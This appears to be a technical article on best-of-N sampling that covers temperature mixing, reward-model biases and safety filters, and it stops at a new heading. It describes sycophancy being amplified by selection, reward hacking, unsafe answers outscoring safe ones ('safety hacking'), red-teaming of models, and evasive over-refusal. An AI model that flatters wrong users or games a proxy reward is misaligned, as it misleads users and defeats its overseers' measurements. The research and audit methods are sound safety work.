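Testing whether real questions differ enough for mixing temperatures to help requires a lot of sampling. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) used about 14,000 GPU-hours to do it. They tested four open models, from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-OSS 20B, on programming problems (LiveCodeBench), mathematics (MATH-500) and multiple-choice puzzles about what characters believe about each other's beliefs (Hi-ToM). They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures and graded them automatically.

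A question's success profile is its success rate plotted against temperature. Nearly all the profiles had one of two shapes. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the same answer, so its success rate is either 100% or 0%. If that answer is right, the success rate falls steadily as the temperature rises. If it is wrong, the success rate rises from zero to a single peak, then falls as the answers degrade. The fitting procedure allowed only one peak, so the smooth curves can't prove that there is just one, but Orly and colleagues report that very few questions departed from the pattern, and most of those only slightly.

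They define a question's hardness as −1/ln(1 − p), where p is the success rate at its best temperature. This is the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of success, which is about 10 when p is 10% and about 100 when p is 1%. Harder questions usually had higher best temperatures. On MATH-500, excluding questions whose best temperature was near zero, the average best temperature rose with hardness from 0.74 to 0.90 for GPT-OSS 20B, but fell from 1.14 to 0.99 for Qwen3-8B. Harder questions also had a narrower range of temperatures at which the success rate was at least half its maximum, but the range shrank only with the logarithm of hardness. Even in the difficulty band where a single temperature suited the smallest share of MATH-500 questions, that share was between a third and two thirds, depending on the model.

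With the profiles in hand, finding the best mixture is an optimization problem. Let p_ij be the success rate on question i at temperature j, and n_j the number of candidates drawn at that temperature, with all the n_j adding up to N. Over M questions, the average failure rate is

(1/M) × Σ_i ∏_j (1 − p_ij)^(n_j)

If the n_j can be fractions, this function is convex, so any local minimum a solver finds is also a global minimum. Searching nearby whole numbers then gives a usable allocation.

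The next table shows the share of LiveCodeBench questions for which Mistral 7B wrote at least one correct program among N candidates. It excludes questions the model almost never solved at any temperature.

| N | Temperature 0.3 | Best single temperature | Even spread over 16 temperatures | Optimal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 18.6% (at 0.3) | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| 16 | 38.0% | 47.5% (at 0.8) | 41.9% | 47.5% |
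| 128 | 55.3% | 74.4% (at 0.9) | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| 512 | 66.0% | 89.1% (at 1.0) | 83.3% | 89.1% |

At N = 512, a developer who used the temperature that works best for a single answer would lose 23 points. Mixing temperatures adds no visible benefit once the temperature suits N. For every model and benchmark in the study, the optimal mixture never beat the best single temperature at N = 1, 16, 256 or 1,024.

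That comparison favours the single temperature, because Orly and colleagues chose and scored it on the same questions, while they scored the mixture on held-out questions. For LiveCodeBench they also report held-out scores for both. On those scores, the mixture led clearly with Mistral 7B at only two of 18 values of N, by 0.9 points each time. In both cases two neighbouring temperatures had tied on the full set, so leaving out one question could change which one was chosen.

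The gain is small because splitting a pool is expensive. Suppose two questions peak at different temperatures, each with success rate P_peak, and neither succeeds at the other's peak. Both have rate P_mid at a temperature in between. A split pool gives each question N/2 useful candidates at P_peak, while a pool at the middle temperature gives each of them N candidates at P_mid. When the rates are small, success depends on the number of useful candidates times their rate, so splitting wins only if

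P_peak > 2 × P_mid

Real profiles have tails, so a candidate drawn near one question's peak has some chance of succeeding on the other. For bell-shaped profiles of equal width, the threshold drops from 2 to about 1.65, which means the peaks must lie more than two standard deviations apart.

The choice of temperature also matters mainly for questions of middling difficulty. At any temperature, a pool nearly always contains a correct answer to an easy question and almost never to a very hard one. At N = 16, the questions that benefit most from extra candidates have success rates between roughly 1% and 18%. The temperatures that work best for questions of similar difficulty tend to overlap, so one setting can serve most of them.

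The tuning questions therefore do not have to match the difficulty of what users ask. Orly and colleagues randomly distorted the mix of difficulties in their tuning set. With distortions of 1 to 2 nats of KL divergence, 99% of the resulting temperature choices lost less than a tenth of the original performance.

Mixing temperatures helps more when a system handles prompts that need very different temperatures, such as factual questions where any randomness hurts accuracy and puzzles where the model's usual answer is wrong. If the developer can tell such prompts apart in advance, giving each kind its own temperature works even better. In the example with questions A and B, that would raise the average from 61% to 76%.

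A developer who cannot tune the temperature at all can also use an even spread, since some candidates will be sampled at a suitable temperature. Orly and colleagues consider this a reasonable fallback, but how far it falls short of the best single temperature varies widely. On LiveCodeBench at N = 256, the best single temperature solved 2% to 15% more questions than the even spread. On Hi-ToM at N = 16, it solved about a third to three quarters more.

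The best temperatures on Hi-ToM were high, reaching 3.0 for Qwen3-8B, and this may be partly due to guessing. Each puzzle lists 15 options, and the grader took the first option named in a response as its answer. Sixteen random guesses would include the correct option 67% of the time. A lucky guess counts as correct when graded against an answer key, but a reward model may not select it.

### The case for many temperatures

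Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) are much more optimistic about mixing temperatures in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*. They gave four Qwen3 models 1,024 attempts per question at a temperature of 0.6, then 1,024 attempts at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2. Across five benchmarks, the share of questions solved at least once was 7.3 percentage points higher with the full range. But the full range used about 12 times as many attempts, so this figure doesn't separate the effect of varying the temperature from that of a larger N.

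On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, increasing Qwen3-4B's attempts from 1,024 to 13,312 at a single temperature solved no more problems, after excluding correct answers that GPT-5 judged to be lucky guesses. Spreading the same 13,312 attempts over several temperatures solved two more problems, or 6.67% of the 30.

Wu and colleagues conclude that some hard problems are solvable only at particular temperatures. In their case study, the model solved a problem in two of 1,024 attempts at 0.7 and in none at 0.9. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because if the true rate were two in 1,024 at both temperatures, 1,024 attempts would still produce no successes 14% of the time. Across many hard problems and 12 temperatures, chance alone will create gaps like this one.

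The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Orly and colleagues excluded questions with a best success rate below 0.1% and stopped at N = 1,024. The extra problems that Wu and colleagues solved are near or beyond those limits, and finding them took thousands of attempts and an answer key. For a developer who plans to score 8 or 64 candidates, Orly and colleagues' results are more relevant.

Wu and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation needed for mixing temperatures. They dropped temperatures of 0.3 and below, because higher temperatures produced the same solutions. They also stopped sampling early on a question once the same answer made up at least 80% of the answers at every temperature. This cut computation by 25% to 79% and did not lower scores on the mathematics and programming benchmarks. On Hi-ToM, however, Qwen3-1.7B lost 13 of the 18 points it had gained from mixing.

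### Choosing one temperature without labelled data

Tuning the temperature normally requires questions with known answers. Du and colleagues' method, TURN, requires only the model and some typical prompts. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

1. Generate answers to sample prompts at temperatures of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
2. Average the entropy over tokens at each temperature, and take the logarithm.
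3. Find the temperature at which the resulting curve starts to bend upwards.
4. For best-of-N sampling, add 0.1.

The upward bend marks the temperature at which mistakes start to cause further mistakes. Du and colleagues add 0.1 to this temperature for best-of-N sampling because, unlike a majority vote, it needs only one good candidate.

Du and colleagues tested TURN on 100 short programming problems from the MBPP benchmark, with 128 candidates per problem and unit tests as a perfect scorer. For 11 of 13 models, TURN chose a temperature at which accuracy was within two points of the best. The average loss compared with a full grid search was 0.59%. A fixed temperature of 0.9 lost only 0.9%, while 0.1 lost 22.5%, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding a temperature that is far too low. As a rule of thumb, they suggest 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models fine-tuned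 on the task.

TURN gives the same temperature for every N. Du and colleagues found that the best temperature range shifts slowly once N exceeds 32, but the best setting for Mistral 7B on LiveCodeBench still rose from 0.8 at N = 16 to 1.0 at N = 512. Temperatures slightly above TURN's choice are worth testing when the scorer is exact and the pool is very large.

### When a reward model does the scoring

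All four temperature studies graded answers by correctness. Using a reward model makes high-temperature sampling riskier because the model has to reject every bad candidate, and a high-temperature pool contains more of them. The formula for mixed pools also gives the chance of selecting a bad candidate. If 1% of low-temperature candidates and 5% of high-temperature ones are wrong answers that the reward model overrates enough to rank first, then with N = 16, an all-low pool returns one of them 15% of the time, an evenly mixed pool 39%, and an all-high pool 56%.

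Reward models may make more such errors at high temperatures, because they learn from comparisons between fairly ordinary answers and hot sampling produces text unlike that training data. Gibberish probably does little harm, since a reward model can easily rank it last. Fluent answers with an invented detail are more dangerous. The best temperature is therefore probably lower for a learned scorer than for an exact check, but none of these studies measured the difference.

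In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) sampled half of each candidate pool from Google's Gemma-2B-IT at a low temperature and half at a higher one. They then selected an answer using a reward model trained under differential privacy, which guarantees that no single record has much influence on the result. They illustrate this with a single prompt, in which a user asks for a chief executive's phone number. The procedure returned an invented number with 2 or 4 candidates and a refusal with 8, 16 or 32. The human label for that prompt also favoured a refusal.

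This example shows that a privately trained reward model can steer Gemma's output from a fabrication to a refusal without changing Gemma. It provides no evidence that mixing temperatures helped, because Cho and Sun show no pool drawn at a single temperature, and a larger N makes a refusal more likely at any temperature where refusals occur. One prompt also can't show how often the method works. On held-out pairs, the reward model scored the preferred answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time, so a larger pool could well lead to a worse choice on other prompts. A proper test would use many prompts and compare the mixed pool with pools of the same size at each single temperature.

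### What mixing does to the KL formula and the cap

A pool with fixed numbers of hot and cool candidates does not come from a single distribution, so the usual formulas for the KL divergence and the win rate no longer apply. Let π_k be the model's distribution at temperature k, and F_k(y) the share of its answers that score lower than y. If there are no ties, the distribution of the returned answer is

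π_mix(y | x) = Σ_k n_k × π_k(y | x) × F_k(y)^(n_k − 1) × ∏_{j≠k} F_j(y)^(n_j)

Each F is at most 1, so the probability of an answer cannot exceed Σ_k n_k × π_k(y | x). This limit replaces the cap of N and can be much looser. The model in the earlier example gives dangerous instructions once in a million answers, but it might do so once in 10,000 at a higher temperature. With 32 candidates at each temperature, the limit would then be 3,232 in a million, about 50 times the limit for 64 candidates at the lower temperature. Safety tests at only the lower temperature would not reveal the higher limit.

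Picking each candidate's temperature at random makes the usual KL formula valid again. All N candidates then come from one distribution, the average over the temperatures, and the formula bounds how far selection moves the output from that average. It does not include the distance between that average and the model at its normal temperature. Random picking also lowers the success rate slightly, because some pools get too many candidates at one temperature. When a coin flip sets the temperature for each of the eight candidates, the average success rate on questions A and B is 60% instead of 61%.

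A system that mixes temperatures should log every candidate's temperature and score, and which candidate won. If high-temperature candidates make up half the pool but win 5% of the time, most of the compute used to generate them is wasted. If they win 70% of the time, they may be better, or the reward model may be overrating them. To find out which, the developer can sample prompts where a high-temperature candidate won and have people, or an exact check, compare it with the best-scoring low-temperature candidate. If the high-temperature winners lose these comparisons despite their higher scores, the temperature is too high for that reward model.

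### Varied pools can still return uniform answers

A diverse pool does not guarantee diverse answers across repeated runs. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, in which four policies have 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% support. Suppose a model recommends the policies in those proportions, and the reward model always scores the most popular one slightly above the others. Best-of-8 then recommends that policy 99.8% of the time, even though most pools contain several policies.

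Raising the temperature does little to widen the range of views that users see if the reward model keeps scoring the same view highest. A developer who cares about that range should therefore run best-of-N sampling many times, with fresh candidates each time, and compare the returned answers. Comparing candidates within one pool only shows whether they differed enough to make the selection meaningful.

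Diversity scores can also be misleading when quality drops. Slocum and colleagues found that the distance between embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, kept growing with temperature even as the answers degenerated. However, an AI judge asked about diversity of content rated answers at the highest temperatures as less diverse.

### Other ways to vary the candidates

Min-p sampling discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Slocum and colleagues found that this stabilized sampling at high temperatures. They also developed a training method that acts roughly like a temperature on whole answers instead of single tokens, so the most likely answers stay the most likely as variety increases. With 128 candidates, a model trained this way solved 58.3% of the hard GSM8K problems, compared with 54.1% for an ordinary model at its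 best temperature. When they added min-p sampling to both, the ordinary model did better on the hard GSM8K problems, while their method did better on the harder MATH benchmark. Min-p sampling needs no retraining, so it is easier to try first.

Temperature changes the text token by token and may never produce a different approach. If a geometry problem needs coordinates and the model nearly always uses angles and triangles, a developer can add an instruction to use coordinates to the prompt for a few candidates. The formula for mixed pools still applies, with a separate success rate for each version of the prompt. The reward model should score every candidate against the user's original prompt, because scores for different prompts are not comparable and a candidate should not earn credit for following an instruction the user never gave.

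Another option is to show the model its earlier candidates and ask for a different one. This avoids most repeats, but the model can no longer generate the candidates in parallel, and a false assumption in the first can carry over to the rest. Asking for a numbered list of five answers in one response takes less compute, because the model processes the prompt only once, though each answer is likely to be shorter. In both cases the candidates depend on one another, so multiplying their failure rates gives the wrong probability that all of them fail, and the developer has to measure success on whole pools instead.

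Small changes to the input, such as paraphrasing the question or shuffling the examples or answer options, can help when an error depends on incidental wording. A careless paraphrase can change the question's meaning, which is another reason to score candidates against the original question. The temperature studies did not compare any of these methods with a well-tuned temperature, so the fair baseline is ordinary sampling at that temperature with the same number of generated tokens.

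Cho and Sun suggest drawing candidates from several public models and using one reward model to select among them. Different models are likely to make different mistakes, so the pool may include a good answer that no single model would have produced. The limit on how often rare harms occur then depends on every model in the pool, and one unsafe model can largely determine that limit.

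## Checking which behaviours the selection amplifies

Best-of-N sampling makes a trait more common if answers with that trait are overrepresented among the reward model's highest scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give an exact formula for the change in the trait's rate in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). The change equals N times the covariance between having the trait and the answer's score percentile raised to the power N − 1. At N = 64, an answer at the 99th percentile is about 400 times as likely to be selected as one at the 90th. A reward model's average score for a trait can therefore be a poor guide to how selection changes the trait's rate, so developers have to measure that rate before and after selection.

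### Length and format

The reward model that Stiennon and colleagues built in 2020 was biased towards long summaries. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) checked five open reward models for the same bias. Four were recent models near the top of a public leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa. For each school mathematics problem, the researchers paired a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct answer of about 171 words, and then with a correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model with no length bias would pick the correct answer equally often in both pairings. The DeBERTa model did better when the correct answer was long. Several of the newer models did worse and sometimes ranked the short wrong answer above the long correct one, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for length bias.

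Fein and colleagues also drew 64 candidates per prompt from a small Llama model and measured the correlation between length and score within each pool. The highest-scoring of 64 candidates is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the pool's mean score. If average length changes in proportion to score, multiplying the correlation by 2.34 gives the expected change in length from selecting that candidate. The table shows these changes in standard deviations of length within the pool.

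| Reward model | General requests (AlpacaEval) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.39 | +0.69 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.31 | +0.05 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.21 | −0.06 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.15 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.14 | +0.07 |

Selecting with Skywork-Llama-8B lengthens answers to general requests but barely changes the length of mathematics answers, so the result of a length check on one kind of prompt does not apply to another.

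The correlation has to be measured within each pool. If essay requests get longer answers and higher scores than factual questions, length and score will correlate across prompts even if length never decides which candidate wins. An earlier correction method cut the correlation across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average size of the correlation within pools rose from 0.10 to 0.12.

A length preference does not necessarily do harm. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction in each reward model's internal activations that tracked length, the DeBERTa model's best-of-64 accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. For the other four models, accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points or less.

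Reward models also respond to style. Fein and colleagues measured how typical 4,800 answers were of each of ten language models, and compared this with the answers' rewards. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. If a developer draws candidates from several language models, a preference like this can determine which model's answers users see.

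### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, drew 32 answers per prompt from a version of Anthropic's Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. They selected among them with the preference model behind Claude 2, and measured three behaviours:

- giving an argument warmer feedback when the user claims to like it
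- shifting a factual answer towards the user's guess
- repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem

As N rose from 1 to 32, the model changed its factual answers less and repeated fewer mistakes about poems. But such mistakes became more common during reinforcement learning with the same preference model. Whether a behaviour becomes more or less common in training therefore does not reliably predict how best-of-N selection will affect it.

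Sharma and colleagues compared this scorer with a second version that had a request for truthful answers added to the start of each conversation. The second version consistently selected less sycophantic answers. So even where selection reduced sycophancy, the ordinary scorer had failed to select less sycophantic candidates from the same pools.

A harder test used 266 common misconceptions, with N = 4,096 and candidates from a model told to agree with the user. On the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the Claude 2 preference model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An idealized scorer that always ranks truthful answers first did so about 25% of the time, only when the pool contained no truthful answer. The preference model therefore chose a sycophantic answer over an available truthful one in about half of these cases. The 75% figure is weak evidence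 about ordinary pools, because these candidates came from a deliberately sycophantic model.

Some of the preference for sycophantic answers may be a preference for detail. The preference model ranked a persuasive sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the model ranked the sycophantic answer higher only 45% of the time, even on the hardest misconceptions.

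Shapira and colleagues found that the effect differs from prompt to prompt, which likely explains mixed results like these. They took factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or challenges a correct one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. When the researchers ran ordinary best-of-N sampling, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others.

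An overall average can hide amplification that occurs on only some prompts. If selection raises agreement with false claims from 20% to 40% on 35% of prompts and lowers it from 20% to 9% on the rest, the overall rate stays at about 20%. The size of the effect also depends on the reference model. If that model almost always corrects a particular error, the candidate pool contains few sycophantic answers to select.

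Recent reward models still reward agreement with users who are wrong. Fein and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time. The rate also varied by subject, and for Skywork-Llama-8B it was 51% on school mathematics and 12% on a set of general-knowledge questions.

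### Confident tone

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of tone by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to an answer without changing the rest. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

This test compared pairs of answers. With a larger pool, if the reward model always ranks hedged answers below direct ones, best-of-N selects a hedged answer only when every candidate is hedged. In this extreme case, a model that hedges 80% of the time would hedge in only 0.8¹⁶, or 2.8%, of best-of-16 answers. That is a serious loss on questions the model is unsure about, where the hedge is the user's main warning.

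Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. That label was a poor guide to whether the reward model could answer the question correctly, with correlations ranging from 0.00 to 0.35.

### Refusal and harmlessness

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers try to make Anthropic's models say harmful things. The workers did not know which of four systems they faced: a plain language model, one prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, one trained by reinforcement learning, or one that used selection. The selection system drew 16 answers from the prompted model, ranked them with a preference model for harmlessness and showed the worker the two best. The worker continued from the more harmful one, so this was a slightly weaker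 form of best-of-16.

The selection system was the hardest to attack at all three model sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, according to the workers' ratings of their own success. The prompted model was no harder to attack than the plain one. Selection and reinforcement learning scored the same on an automatic harmlessness measure at the largest size. That score is weak evidence, because it came from the preference model that had selected the answers and supplied the training reward. The human ratings have problems too, since reviewers who rated a sample of the same attacks agreed only modestly on which had succeeded.

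Ganguli and colleagues suspected, from reading the answers, that the selection system was harmless largely because it was evasive. They did not report how often each system evaded a harmless question, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain in safety came from better answers and how much from evasion.

### When a safety filter comes before the reward model

Many systems judge safety and quality separately. They draw N candidates, discard those that a safety classifier rejects, and return the highest-scoring candidate left, or decline to answer if none are left. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* that a larger N can make such a system less safe. They call it safety hacking when the returned answer passes the classifier but is unsafe.

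Safety hacking requires two errors. First, the filter lets some unsafe answers through, which the researchers call contamination. Then the reward model gives one of them the highest score. Increasing N adds both safe and unsafe answers, so the outcome depends on which group contains the highest-scoring answer.

Let S(t) be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above some threshold t, and let U(t) be the same probability for an unsafe draw. If at least one unsafe candidate scores above t and no safe one does, the system returns an unsafe answer. This gives a lower bound:

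P(unsafe answer) ≥ (1 − S(t))^N − (1 − S(t) − U(t))^N

If at least one safe candidate scores above t and no unsafe one does, the system returns a safe answer. This gives an upper bound:

P(unsafe answer) ≤ 1 − (1 − U(t))^N + (1 − S(t) − U(t))^N

Both bounds hold for every t, so one can choose t to make each as tight as possible. For example, suppose 1% of draws are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. Setting t to the highest safe score makes S(t) zero and the lower bound 1 − 0.99^N. The system then returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time at N = 100 and at least 99% at N = 500.

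If unsafe answers have a heavier upper tail than safe ones, meaning that they receive very high scores more often, the probability of selecting an unsafe answer approaches 1 as N grows. When the reward model's errors are normally distributed, a larger standard deviation on unsafe answers is enough to cause this. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes the same comparison of upper tails for correct and incorrect answers.

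Best-of-N sampling can amplify a rare unsafe behaviour even when the filter and the reward model are both accurate on average. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is unsafe but passes the filter and scores slightly above the rest, and both models are right about everything else. Their average errors are tiny, yet the system returns an unsafe answer 6% of the time at N = 64 and 95% of the time at N = 3,000.

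Wachi and colleagues first simulated the effect. Of the simulated candidates, 39% were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the other 60%. The reward model's errors were five times as large on the unsafe candidates that passed as on the safe ones. The share of unsafe answers rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192. When the researchers made the errors equally large for both groups, the share fell to zero by N = 32. When they picked at random among the candidates that passed, it stayed near its starting level. A large N was therefore harmful only when the reward model chose the answer and made larger errors on unsafe candidates.

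They then sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 harmful requests from public safety benchmarks. They used a separate classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, to identify the unsafe answers. The table shows unsafe answers as a share of the prompts that the system answered. The last two columns split the N = 256 figure by cause.

| Safety filter | Reward model | N = 1 | N = 256 | No safe candidate passed | An unsafe candidate outscored the safe ones |
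|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Skywork-Llama-8B | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With 256 candidates, the pool almost always contained a safe answer that had passed the filter, so nearly all the remaining failures came from the ranking. With the same candidates and filter, replacing the Beaver reward model with Skywork turned an increase into a decrease. A developer who tests only the filter would miss this difference.

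The system with ShieldGemma also declined less often as N grew, from 14% of prompts to 1%, because a larger pool nearly always contains a candidate that passes. The table excludes declined prompts, so it understates the increase in unsafe answers, which rose from roughly 10% to 15% of all prompts.

Wachi and colleagues also derive a limit that does not grow with N. Let κ be the unsafe share of answers that pass the filter, and let C be the average density ratio of the returned answers relative to all answers that pass. Then

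P(unsafe answer) ≤ κ + √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

With κ = 1% and C = 2, the limit is 11%. Picking the best of 64 candidates that pass has a C of about 32, which raises the limit to 57%. To keep C low, the researchers cap the rewards and choose at random among the candidates that pass, giving higher-scoring ones better odds. In the simulation, this kept the unsafe share between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N. But softer selection gives less weight to a reward model's good judgments as well as its bad ones. With the Skywork reward model, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the highest score.

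The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes. Every prompt was a harmful request, so these percentages do not apply to ordinary traffic. The theory also assumes independent candidates. Wachi and colleagues suggest that search methods that use earlier scores to guide later candidates may amplify filter errors more, but they did not test this.

### Running a trait audit

A developer can check for these effects before release with a single set of stored candidates:

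1. Choose the traits, and write down how to detect each one, before looking at any selected answers.
2. Collect prompts on which each trait matters.
3. Draw a large pool for every prompt, such as 256 candidates, at the temperature the system will use. Score and label every candidate.
4. Calculate each trait's rate at N = 1, 4, 16 and 64 from the same pools.
5. Compare each rate with the highest rate that selection could have produced.
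6. Read a sample of winners beside the runners-up.

The detection rule matters because different measures of one trait can disagree widely. When *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on questions it should have been unsure about, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time in words and 80% of the time on a numerical scale. Headings, bullet points and words are easy to count. For tone, a developer can start from the word lists in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which count "might", "perhaps" and "seems" as hedged and "definitely" and "clear" as confident.

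Measuring refusal requires both harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound sensitive. *RISA* (2026) distinguishes under-refusal, which is answering the harmful ones, from over-refusal, which is refusing the harmless ones. The five-point scale in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) is more useful than a yes-or-no label because it also captures evasive answers. It runs from a direct answer, through hedged or partial help, to a refusal that lectures the user.

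Sycophancy also takes several forms. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists separate benchmarks for giving in under repeated pressure (SYCON Bench) and for flattering a user's self-image (ELEPHANT). A model that corrects factual errors could still do badly on either.

The temperature in step 3 affects the starting rates. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined prompts that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refuses at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 2, 43% of samples departed from the usual refusal within the first four tokens, and about half of those did not begin with any known refusal phrase.

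For step 4, there is no need to generate new pools for each N. Rank the M stored candidates for a prompt from the lowest score (k = 1) to the highest (k = M). If there are no ties, candidate k wins in a random subset of N with probability

C(k − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up these probabilities for the candidates with the trait gives its rate at that N, which the developer then averages over prompts. The largest N should be well below M, or a few top-scoring candidates will determine the result. Error bars should reflect variation between prompts, since 256 answers to one prompt say little about the next.

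The ceiling for step 5 is the share of pools that contain the trait, which for a rare trait is about N times the base rate. If 1% of ordinary answers open with a compliment, the ceiling at N = 16 is about 16%. A measured rate of 14% would mean that the reward model picks an answer with a compliment almost whenever the pool contains one, while 2% would suggest a weak preference.

The ceiling of N times the base rate also limits how often best-of-N can return harms that never appear in the audit. Suppose the audit stores 256 candidates for each of 200 prompts, and none of the 51,200 contains a certain dangerous instruction. With 95% confidence, the base rate on those prompts is below about 0.006%, so best-of-64 would return the instruction less than 0.4% of the time.

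In step 6, readers should not know which answer scored highest. At N = 64, the top two answers both come from roughly the top 3% of scores, so they will often share the features that the reward model scores highly, and comparing them shows only what separated two high-scoring answers. Adding a random candidate from the same pool lets readers see how selection changes the answers overall.

### Telling a wanted change from a side effect

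A change in a trait's rate can be an improvement. Longer answers may be more complete, and a model that used to help with dangerous requests should refuse more often. A good test is to measure the trait on two sets of prompts where its rate should move in opposite directions. For example, refusals should rise on harmful requests and fall on harmless ones, and agreement should rise when the user is right and fall when the user is wrong. If the rate moves the same way on both sets, the reward model is probably responding to the trait itself.

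Fein and colleagues found that Skywork-Qwen-8B's scores favoured agreeing with users 96% of the time when the users were right and 24% when they were wrong, so the scores mostly favoured correct answers. The DeBERTa model's scores favoured agreement 60% of the time when users were right and 63% when they were wrong.

To check whether the reward model favours length or formatting, a developer can pad a correct answer without adding information, or remove its headings, and score it again. If the score changes, the reward model is rewarding form. The developer can also pair each selected answer with another candidate of similar length from the same pool and ask people which is better. If people prefer the selected answers to random candidates but not to candidates of similar length, the extra length probably explains the improvement, and asking the model for fuller answers might achieve the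 same result with a single sample.

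## Recognizing when more candidates make answers worse

Selecting the highest-scoring candidate favors answers the reward model overrates as well as answers that are better, but this alone does not make answers worse as N grows. In over-optimization, also called reward hacking, increasing N keeps raising the proxy reward while the true reward falls. This happens only when the reward model has a particular kind of error.

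### Why ordinary noise only slows improvement

Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus an error unrelated to the answer's quality, and that the true reward and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. Then, on average, half of an answer's lead over the mean proxy score comes from quality and half from error. The table shows the selected answer's gains in standard deviations of the true reward.

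| N | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 1,024 | 4.59 | 2.30 |

The selected answer delivers half of what its score promises at every N, but it never stops improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule for normal distributions:

gain in true reward = gain in proxy reward × Var(r*) / (Var(r*) + Var(error))

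This is called the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The shortfall in the table grows from 0.73 to 2.30 while the answers improve, so a widening gap between proxy and true reward is not evidence that the answers are getting worse.

Some reward model errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score and so still ranks answers exactly as the true reward does.

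### What has to go wrong at the top of the ranking

Since only ranks matter, the useful thing to plot is the average true reward of answers at each score percentile F. Call this the response curve, q(F). Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use it to write the average true reward of best-of-N, V_N, and the value of one more candidate:

V_N = ∫ q(F) × N × F^(N−1) dF

V_(N+1) − V_N = ∫ F^N × (1 − F) × q′(F) dF

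Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and q′ is the slope of the response curve. A new candidate changes the result only if it outscores all the others. The second formula weights the slope at each percentile F by the chance that the new candidate moves the result past F. This happens when the first N candidates all fall below F, with probability F^N, and the new one lands above it, with probability 1 − F. The weight, F^N(1 − F), peaks at F = N/(N + 1), which is the 80th percentile for N = 4 and the 98.5th for N = 64. More candidates can therefore hurt only if the response curve slopes downwards somewhere, and the location of that downward slope determines the N at which the harm appears.

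Adding candidates can make answers worse even if the reward model's ranking is unreliable only at the very top. Suppose that 30% of the answers in the bottom half of the ranking are correct and 70% of those in the top half are correct, except in the top 1%, where only 10% are.

| N | 1 | 6 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers returned | 49% | 66% | 61% | 42% | 15% |

On a standard accuracy test, this reward model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one 69% of the time. Without the defect, the figure would be 70%. Few developers would notice the difference, but at N = 64 the defect lowers the accuracy of the selected answers by 28 percentage points.

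### How many times the curve can turn

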